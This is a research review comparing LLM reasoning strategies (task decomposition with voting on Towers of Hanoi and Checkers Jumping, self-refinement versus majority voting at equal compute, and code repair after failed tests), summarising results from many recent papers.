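Towers of Hanoi is a convenient test for long tasks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without making any single move much harder.

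In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to write out all the moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to think less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

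Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test confused reasoning with writing out a very long list. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When asked for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise figure. Lawsen and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) both pointed out that some versions of River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, had no solution.

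Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They removed the impossible River Crossing cases and noted that models already failed with three pairs of people, where the solution has 11 moves. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their strongest point was that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The model was then far from running out of space, and stopping early to save space can't explain a wrong move.

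Both sides seem partly right. The models could write the algorithm as a program, but they could not reliably carry out its steps themselves in one long answer. Sprague and colleagues found much the same with word problems, where a correct plan helped little until the model or some software worked through it.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The next call received that position but none of the earlier history.

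They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The software also threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long responses were often a sign of confusion, with an error rate of around 10%, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

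This fits the formula. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of finishing, while a lead of two gives only about 35%. Without voting, the model would probably have made an error within the first few thousand moves.

The supplied strategy can't explain the success by itself, because a supplied strategy had not helped models that wrote the whole solution in one answer. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, so splitting the task loses no necessary information. Each move has one correct answer in a fixed format, so software can count the votes. Someone had also already worked out how to divide the task. The result shows that a model can reliably carry out an enormous number of simple steps, but not that the same system could find the steps for a new problem.

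The errors were not fully independent either. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### When the same step keeps going wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that such steps are a serious problem in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. Two groups of $n$ pieces face each other in a row with one empty space between them and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so $n = 12$ needs only 168. The models again had the strategy in their prompts.

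Making one call per move generally worked better than writing the whole solution in one response. It also tended to beat a method that restarted from the current position whenever the model chose to stop, so the advantage came from separating the steps and not only from keeping the context short. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves per call.

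On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. On Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but from $n = 12$ a few were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix these moves because the wrong answer gets the most votes. Later calls can't detect the mistake either, because they have no record of earlier moves.

To solve this, the researchers put some context back. The software first asks for several independent votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and the software takes a vote among the predictions for the current move. A wrong move can lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole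 puzzle.

| Method | $n = 11$ | $n = 12$ | $n = 13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Voting, with longer sequences when votes disagree | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The longer sequences slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy on easy moves, so it makes sense to use them only when the votes disagree. Different models also had trouble with different moves, which suggests that combining votes from several models could help, but the study did not test that.

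### When splitting pays

Splitting works best when a short message can contain everything the next call needs. A puzzle position or a self-contained question can do this, but a summary of a word problem often leaves out something necessary. Including the original problem along with the summary usually adds few tokens. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues, including it at every stage raised the median number of tokens by only 17%.

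If a long chain depends on voting, the model must also be right more often than wrong at its hardest step, not just on average, as Checkers Jumping shows. The software must be able to tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for a move or a number but much harder for a translated paragraph.

The sub-tasks also have to suit the model that will carry them out. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, tested this with two small networks that together wrote programs from example inputs and outputs. One network proposed the result of the next step, and the other wrote code to produce it. In one example, the first step should have subtracted 2 from each number in the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 to give 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. The first network proposed 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers were right, but no available operation could produce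 this list, because it would have to turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

Training the first network on feedback from the second made its proposals match the reference steps less often, but the second network wrote correct programs from them more often. The trained pair also solved some tasks that the second network failed when given the reference steps. A decomposition that looks right to a person may therefore work poorly for a particular model.

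A single call is still the first thing to try for one problem of ordinary length. Separate calls are more promising for several hard questions, or for a procedure too long to follow reliably in one answer. If the steps are as mechanical as those in Towers of Hanoi, having the model write a program and then running it takes less computation.

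## On mathematics and code, does revision beat planning or sampling again?

Revision usually doesn't beat planning or sampling again. When software can count matching answers or run tests, new attempts have mostly improved results more per token than revising an old one, at least with small models. Telling a model to plan first takes little extra computation, but it also added little in the most careful comparison at equal computation. A recent paper reports large gains from revision, but revision used many times as much computation as the vote it was compared with.

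### Using the right answer to decide when to stop

Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on knowing the correct answers, which a user would not have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that the software in these experiments stopped revising once an answer matched the correct one, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

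Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this check. In each round, the model reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the right answer | Revised without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
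| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Checking which answers are wrong can raise scores a lot by itself. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random guess among the remaining options, for two rounds, it would fix half the errors and raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9, nearly as high as actual revision did.

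Without the check, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell by at most 1.5 points after two rounds with any of three review prompts, while Llama 2 70B's fell by at least 20.

A vague first prompt can also make revision look useful. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly require all of them. With that prompt, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues told the model at the start to include every concept, coverage was 81.8% in its first answer and fell to 75.1% after revision.

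### Giving every method the same budget

Revision also needs more model calls, which could improve accuracy even without revision. Huang and colleagues tested this for debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and respond. On GSM8K, a debate with nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, made the same objection to a wider range of methods. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. One method was Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Voting over ordinary chains of thought usually did better than the more elaborate methods, and Reflexion did worse than both voting and debate.

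There were exceptions. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, voting among solutions written with a plan worked better than voting among ordinary solutions. Tree of Thoughts is a search method that proposes several partial solutions, has a model evaluate them and drops the weak ones. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it gave GPT-4 a large advantage even with the same amount of computation, but with GPT-3.5 it did much worse than voting. Breaking a problem into parts can therefore be worth the extra computation if the model is good enough at recognising dead ends.

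However, GPT-4 failed to reject most of its own wrong answers. When asked whether an answer was correct, it approved 99% of its right answers on GSM8K but rejected only 16% of its wrong ones. It rejected 46% of its wrong answers on the harder MATH problems and only 3% on HotpotQA. When the researchers let Reflexion use the correct answer to decide when to stop, it beat voting by a wide margin. The retries evidently produced right answers, but the model could not reliably distinguish them from wrong ones.

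These results are from older models, with only 100 questions per dataset and no uncertainty intervals. Small differences between methods could easily be chance.

### Planning, revision and voting on the same questions

The usual planning prompt in these comparisons comes from *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu et al., 2023). The prompt replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out, all in one call. This raised GPT-3's average accuracy across six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also told the model to list the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, reached 76.7%, so the extra instructions improved accuracy more than the plan did.

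The longer prompt also kept an advantage when combined with voting, scoring 73.7% on GSM8K, compared with 70.7% for ordinary chains of thought. Both methods used ten samples per question, but they may have used different numbers of tokens.

Mirzaei tested planning, revision and voting on the same questions, with stricter control of compute. The study ran the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. To find how well voting does with any given amount of compute, Mirzaei tested eight vote sizes, from one chain of thought to 16, and averaged 200 draws for each.

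This gives eight points on a curve of accuracy against cost. If a method's cost $c$ falls between two neighbouring points, with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the fair comparison score is

$$a(c) = a_1 + \frac{c - c_1}{c_2 - c_1}\,(a_2 - a_1).$$

The straight-line formula slightly underestimates voting, because the true curve rises quickly and then flattens.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each "equal vote" column gives the score of a vote that uses the same amount of compute as the method to its left. Mirzaei did not test Plan-and-Solve on the largest model.

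| Model and test | One ordinary chain | Plan-and-Solve | Equal vote | Self-Refine | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | – | – | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | – | – | 66.7 | 73.0 |

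Self-Refine scored the same as one ordinary chain of thought in five of the six settings and lower in the sixth, while using about five to six times as many tokens. Either the model rarely changed its answers, or its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Voting improved with the extra tokens, so Self-Refine falls behind it when both use the same number of tokens.

Planning didn't help either. In each setting, Plan-and-Solve answered one to five fewer questions correctly than an ordinary chain, likely in part because the basic prompt already told the model to reason step by step. With the 3B model on MATH-500, Plan-and-Solve beat an equal vote by 4.9 points, but planning probably had little to do with it. The ordinary chain had a similar lead, and both ran at temperature 0 while the vote used samples drawn at 0.7.

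In a direct comparison, Self-Refine beat Plan-and-Solve in three of four settings, by one to five questions out of 150. This is weak evidence that revision beats planning, especially as Self-Refine used four to six times as many tokens.

### How reliable is voting's advantage?

Mirzaei tested debate, Reflexion and other methods against voting at equal cost, in 36 comparisons. No method was reliably better than voting. In ten comparisons, the method was reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods in each setting, but only two of these results remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36. Parts of the paper's text describe an earlier version with 28 comparisons, but the counts given here match its full results.

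In all 18 comparisons, voting beat Self-Refine, forced Reflexion (which always retried three times) and a model choosing among its own samples. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points lower than voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points lower on MATH-500. Forced Reflexion scored 5.5 points lower on GSM8K and 10.1 points lower on MATH-500.

The 18 comparisons exclude the original version of Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its first answers correct, so it never retried. Its Reflexion scores, which were slightly higher than voting in both tests, therefore came from a single chain of thought. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, and scored about 1.5 points below an equal vote on both.

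The experiment could usually detect only differences of five or six points, so a modest benefit from any one method is possible. The limit of 1,024 tokens per call also favoured voting on MATH-500, because a vote can succeed even if some of its solutions are cut off. With the 7B model, every method finished its answer on 109 of the 150 questions. On those, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. A similar restriction with the 3B model raised Plan-and-Solve's lead to a significant 8.5 points, but restricting the questions this way excludes many of the harder ones and doesn't remove the difference in temperature.

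*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results for revision. Self-refinement improved some mid-capability models, but the gain was small relative to the extra tokens used. The weakest model gained almost nothing, and the strongest ones had little room to improve on GSM8K.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

One of Mirzaei's tests isolates the effect of self-judgement. The model wrote eight solutions and picked the one it rated most likely to be right. Mirzaei compared its choice with a majority vote over the same eight.

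| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Voting won by 5 to 17 points with the two smaller models, but the gaps at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time, so position bias was part of its problem.

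The larger model caught up mainly by agreeing with the majority more often. When the two disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. A model would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat voting. Larger models might do so, since even the 7B figures come from only 8 disagreements on GSM8K and 24 on MATH-500.

### Refining eight solutions before the vote

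Revision and voting can also work together. In Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, the model first writes eight independent solutions. It then puts each one through four rounds of three calls:

1. The model continues or rewrites the solution.
2. It looks for errors in the result.
3. It writes a corrected solution using the critique.

A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result. The researchers compared this with a plain vote over eight unrefined solutions on MATH500 and four smaller or harder sets of competition problems. The last column shows the average extra computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

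| Model | MATH500, plain vote | MATH500, refined | Five-test average, plain vote | Five-test average, refined | Extra TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.6 | 39.0 | 44.6 | 2,624 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 58.0 | 13.2 | 25.7 | 728 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 65.8 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 2,184 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 56.2 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 3,257 |

The gains are substantial, but refinement takes far more computation than the plain vote. Generating eight solutions and refining each for four rounds, with three calls per round, takes $8 + 8 \times 4 \times 3 = 104$ calls, compared with eight for the vote. In many of those calls, the model also rereads earlier solutions. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one answer, the published figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much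 for the other models.

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an equal-budget comparison. They divide the gain in average accuracy by the extra computation, which gives 17.1 points per 1,000 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 1.4 and 3.4 for the other models. This ratio measures how efficiently refinement uses the extra computation, but it doesn't show how much a larger vote would have gained from the same computation.

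The critique contributed little. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.6 on MATH500, compared with 58.0 for the full method and 29.4 for the plain vote. About 92% of the gain therefore came from other parts of the process, which still took 72 calls.

That model's initial score is also unusually low. Its single answers were right 26.2% of the time, while the version trained to follow instructions in Mirzaei's experiment scored 47.3% on 150 questions from the same benchmark, and 58.0% with a vote over eight answers. Bilal and colleagues list the model without the "Instruct" label, so it may not have had that training. If so, the later calls might have helped it finish or format its answers more than they corrected its mathematics.

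Some of the other benchmarks are very small. The 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions have 30 problems each, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ten-point gain over the plain vote on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. The two methods tied on AIME 2024. The AMC test has 40 problems, and its results went up and down as the researchers added samples or rounds.

Bilal and colleagues argue that more samples would have added little, because a model tends to repeat the same few approaches. On AIME 2024, increasing the number of samples from 2 to 32 raised the number of distinct kinds of solutions only from about 1.2 to 2.5. Mirzaei's curves also flatten, with the smallest model's GSM8K score rising by less than two points when the vote doubled from 8 to 16 chains. Refinement might therefore still beat a vote over 104 solutions, but the researchers did not test this.

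They also give a theoretical argument that is less convincing. Suppose the answer a model "intends" to a question is right with probability $\lambda$, and that with probability $h$ a random slip replaces it with one of the other $k-1$ possible answers. The chance that a single attempt is right is

$$\lambda(1-h) + \frac{h(1-\lambda)}{k-1},$$

which is lower than $\lambda$ if the model does better than guessing. Bilal and colleagues conclude that resampling can't remove this loss, since each sample is exposed to the same slips. But if the intended answer stays the same across samples, voting is a good way to remove it. With five possible answers and a 30% chance of a slip, the intended answer appears in 70% of samples and each of the others in only 7.5%, so the intended answer will nearly always win. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, and then the model may also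 miss the mistake when it reviews its own work.

### Repairing a program after a failed test

Code often comes with tests, which are a much better guide than a model's opinion of its own answer. A test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one, so it can reveal an error that the model overlooked. Tests can also identify a correct program when most attempts are wrong. If each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts passes is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. Stopping once an attempt passes is legitimate because a programmer could run the same tests, although the program may still have other errors.

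In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) used this setting to test whether a model benefits from seeing its failed program. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 Python tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark. If a program failed, the model had up to eight retries, and the software stopped when one passed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with different retry prompts.

| What the model receives | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
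|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The task, the failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The same, with the test output in place of the notice | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The program, the test output and a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repairing a program from test output added 12.2 points compared with no retries, but starting again added 18.3 points with about half the output tokens. The 7B model did slightly better when it first wrote a diagnosis, but the difference was not significant and the method used 2.5 times as many tokens as starting again.

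Showing the small models the test output added between 0 and 2.6 points over telling them only that the program was wrong, and none of these differences was significant. The models therefore gained little from the details of the failure, but every method, including starting again, still relied on the tests to determine when to stop.

Verma attributes the disadvantage of repair to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When a model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it started over. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect.

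The result also held for two DeepSeek-Coder models. Showing the failed program with only a notice that it had failed lowered the smaller model's score by 13.8 points and the larger one's by 4.5, compared with starting again. Across both families, the loss was smaller for models whose first attempts were better. A plausible reason is that staying close to a nearly correct program does less harm, but the pattern comes from only six model configurations.

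Larger models can gain a little from repair. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After a failed test, the model explained the failure and wrote a repaired program. The researchers compared the success rate of repair with that of generating the same number of programs independently. They repeated the analysis with equal numbers of tokens and found the same overall trends.

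The best use of the budget was to write many different programs and repair each one once. On 300 tasks from the APPS benchmark, GPT-4 with ten initial programs and one repair for each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs for each, it had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 independent programs. This fits Verma's results, because varied first attempts make the model less likely to spend most of its budget on a bad one.

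Better explanations improved repair. When a stronger model explained the failures, the weaker models beat both independent sampling and repair based on their own explanations. In another test, programmers wrote feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human feedback and 33.3% with its own. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. So even when a test shows that a program is wrong, the model may misidentify the cause.

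### Evidence from reasoning models and harder problems

No one seems to have published a comparison of ordinary self-refinement and voting using equal compute on a current frontier model. The experiments by Mirzaei and Verma used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the earlier studies used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may be better at finding their own errors, so the size of voting's advantage for them is unknown.

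Lee and colleagues tested frontier models on hard questions, but without a voting baseline. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better answers when it thought for longer, but the extra thinking didn't make repeated revision much more useful.

Working in sequence does give better results in some comparisons that use equal numbers of tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a method in which a model works on a problem, summarises its progress and continues from there. The main models had 4 billion parameters and were tested on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. One sequence of 256,000 tokens did significantly better than a vote over 16 sequences of 16,000 tokens each. If a problem needs a very long solution, short attempts may all stop too early to be useful.

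That method's success doesn't show that critique works, because it continues unfinished work, whereas self-refinement revises a complete answer. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tests something closer to revision, in which each chain of thought builds on earlier ones. It reports that this approach beats parallel voting with the same amount of compute for reasoning models, including the open-weight gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

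The voting rule also mattered in that study. With either six or nine sequential chains, giving more weight to chains in which the model was more certain raised gpt-oss-120B's AIME 2024 score by 6.7 points over a simple majority vote, or two more correct answers out of 30. These results are a good reason not to assume that voting will always do best with reasoning models, but they don't test the separate critique that Self-Refine uses.

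### Why essays and translations have no majority vote

The case against revision is strongest where voting is possible. Software can count matching numerical answers, but essays and translations seldom match word for word. Mirzaei points out that for prose, the practical alternative to revision may therefore be to pick one version arbitrarily, which is much easier for revision to beat than voting is.

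Software can instead choose the text most similar to the others, but the most typical version isn't necessarily the best. If four of five summaries leave out the same important fact, the fifth may be rejected for including it. Asking the model to choose brings back the problem of having it judge its own work. A separate quality metric can help, but the result depends on which errors the metric detects.

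In prose such as a translation, revision can also fix one awkward sentence and keep the rest, while a fresh attempt may fix that sentence but introduce a mistake elsewhere. On a mathematics problem with a single final answer, any change to the answer either corrects it, spoils it or replaces one wrong answer with another. Self-Refine's poor results on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence about how well it would do on an essay.

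## Where does the gain from a second pass come from?

When a strong model revises a weaker model's answers to multiple-choice questions, most of the gain comes from the strong model answering the questions itself. On code, the format of the revision request matters more. A model revising its own work is no more capable than it was on the first attempt, but its earlier reasoning can still help, mainly by keeping it from changing correct answers to wrong ones. Training can make revision more useful and often improves the first answer too.

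### Splitting the gain into parts

Ning and colleagues measured accuracy under four conditions. In their first test, Gemini Flash Lite drafted answers to the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the stronger GPT-5-mini revised them.

| Condition | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: Flash Lite answers directly | 122 | 61.6% |
| $x_2$: GPT-5-mini revises that answer | 157 | 79.3% |
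| $x_3$: GPT-5-mini answers afresh | 151 | 76.3% |
| $x_4$: GPT-5-mini revises an empty draft | 148 | 74.7% |

The total gain of 35 questions splits into content, scaffold and re-solving effects:

$$\underbrace{157 - 122}_{\text{total: } 35} = \underbrace{(157 - 148)}_{\text{content: } +9} + \underbrace{(148 - 151)}_{\text{scaffold: } -3} + \underbrace{(151 - 122)}_{\text{re-solving: } +29}$$

Re-solving added 14.6 percentage points, the scaffold subtracted 1.5, and the draft's content added 4.5. Only the re-solving effect is statistically significant, and sending the questions straight to GPT-5-mini would have captured most of the gain. Replacing the empty draft with the real one turned 16 of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers right and 7 of its right answers wrong.

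With GPT-4o-mini writing the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revising them, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. Gemini scored 89.9% without the drafts, which suggests the gain came mainly from Gemini re-solving the problems rather than correcting the drafts. Re-solving was also the largest effect for both model pairs on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions.

### Why an empty draft helped with code

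The same pairs behaved differently on 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the empty draft was a stub of code.

| Draft writer and reviser | First model alone | Revised draft | Second model afresh | Revised stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |

The scaffold added 25.9 and 42.9 points, much more than re-solving did (10.5 and 14.6). The weak model's code lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.9 points compared with the stub. For the first pair, that loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviser stays too close to the draft's structure, such as a fragile way of reading the input.

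Gemini's accuracy doubled when the model received a useless stub and a request to improve it, a surprisingly large gain. Ning and colleagues think the stub turns the task into completing and repairing a program. A generic stub worked almost as well, so the function name in the stub wasn't an important clue. But no condition used the review prompt without a stub, or the direct prompt with one, so the instruction to look for errors could have produced much of the gain. The direct prompt may also have led to programs that failed for minor reasons, such as mishandling the input.

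### A strong draft and a weak reviser

Ning and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the stronger model wrote the draft.

| Benchmark and weak reviser | Strong model alone | Revised draft | Weak model afresh | Weak model revises an empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Flash Lite | 77.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, Flash Lite | 59.5 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
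| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 |

A strong draft helped the weak reviser in all four cases, by 3.2 to 26.8 points compared with an empty draft. On GPQA, however, keeping the strong model's answer would have been better, because GPT-4o-mini changed many right answers to wrong ones and cut accuracy from 89.9% to 57.6%. On code, the weaker models improved the stronger models' programs, so a second pass can help there even when the reviser is less capable.

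### When a model revises its own answer

None of these pairs tests self-refinement. In self-refinement, the same model writes and revises, so re-solving should add nothing on average. The data fit this inference. Because the roles were swapped, each model answered every benchmark directly twice, and its two scores never differed by more than 1.6 points. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 77.3% and 76.3% on GPQA.

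The remaining possible sources of the gain are the draft's content and the scaffold. The scaffold alone could make self-refinement look very effective. GPT-5-mini's code improved by 25.9 points with a stub that contained no solution, so a similar gain after revising its own program would not prove that the draft's content had helped.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Beyond Self-Consistency*. They had Qwen3-4B solve competition mathematics problems, then solve each one again ten times with its latest solution in the prompt. They labelled this solution "a previous attempt", did not indicate whether it was right, and instructed the model to solve the problem independently. They also tried showing less of the solution, asking for corrections, and substituting a solution to a different problem. The table shows accuracy after the tenth revision, and the percentages of wrong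 answers that each revision corrected and of right answers that it made wrong.

| What the model sees | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer) | 53.8 | – | – |
| Its full solution | 63.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Its final answer only | 59.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Its full solution, with a request to check and correct it | 60.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| A solution to another problem | 50.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |

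The two rates determine whether revision pays. If $a$ is the current accuracy, $f$ the chance of fixing a wrong answer and $b$ the chance of breaking a right one, the accuracy after the next revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

If a revision pass fixes a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b$ of right ones, accuracy $a$ rises when $f(1-a) > ba$. If those rates stay constant over repeated passes, accuracy eventually settles at $f/(f+b)$. When given an unrelated solution to revise, the model had nothing useful to work from, so it in effect had to re-solve the problem. It changed many answers, but the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. When given its own solution, it fixed far fewer wrong answers and broke even fewer right ones, so the benefit came mainly from preserving correct work.

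Scores were 13.0 points higher with the full solution than with an unrelated one, but that may overstate the value of the solution's content, since an unrelated solution could be distracting. The 9.8-point gain over the first answer is a safer estimate, and the final answer alone was enough to produce more than half of it. The method also scored 2.1 points higher than majority voting while using a similar number of tokens. This detailed comparison covers only one small model and two mathematics competitions.

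Verma got the opposite result with code. Small models were less likely to succeed when they saw their own failed programs than when they started again. The difference was about the same when Verma reran the smallest model without compressing its weights. The two results may be compatible. Verma's models retried only after a program had failed its tests, so they had no correct programs to preserve. Qwen3-4B was given both correct and incorrect solutions to revise, and its advantage came largely from leaving the correct ones unchanged.

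### Answers that only become readable

Some apparent corrections don't change the answer. If a model runs out of tokens before stating its result, scoring software marks the response wrong. If a shorter second response states the same result within the token limit, the software records an improvement. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from those where the software could read both answers.

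The researchers mainly tested Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with up to 12 billion parameters, using a prompt that asked the model to review its reasoning and fix any errors. In the 12 tests where the software could not read 5% or more of the first answers, the score generally changed more because answers became readable or unreadable than because one readable answer replaced another. Changing the prompt could even reverse the result. Revision seemed to do harm when the review prompt led to long responses that ran out of tokens, but it seemed to help after the researchers shortened the review and gave clearer instructions about the answer format.

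To check this explanation, Chen and colleagues kept each model's written reasoning and forced the model to give a final answer in a readable format. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between revision's total effect and its effect among readable answers. Forcing an answer required a new request, which may sometimes have changed the answer the model gave.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, gained up to 27.5 points from revision, but in all five tests, none of the net gain came from questions where the software could read both the first and the revised answer. These tests are weak evidence about whether large models can correct themselves, because they were small and more than a fifth of the first answers were unreadable. The smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did change readable answers, often for the worse.

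### Repeated tries with a reliable check

Revision can also look effective because it gives a model more chances. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this with graph colouring, where a model must colour points so that no two connected points have the same colour, and a program can easily check the result. GPT-4 attempted 100 small graphs, with up to 15 rounds of feedback on each.

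| Method | Graphs solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 16 |
| GPT-4 writes the feedback and decides when to stop | 1 |
| GPT-4 writes the feedback, software decides when to stop | 40 |
| Software checks the answer and writes the feedback | about 40 |
| 15 independent answers, software picks a correct one | 40 |

GPT-4 did much worse when it judged its own work because it rejected correct answers. For 40 graphs, it produced a correct colouring at some point but never identified it as correct. For 39 of these graphs, it reported conflicts that did not exist and went on to give a wrong answer. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

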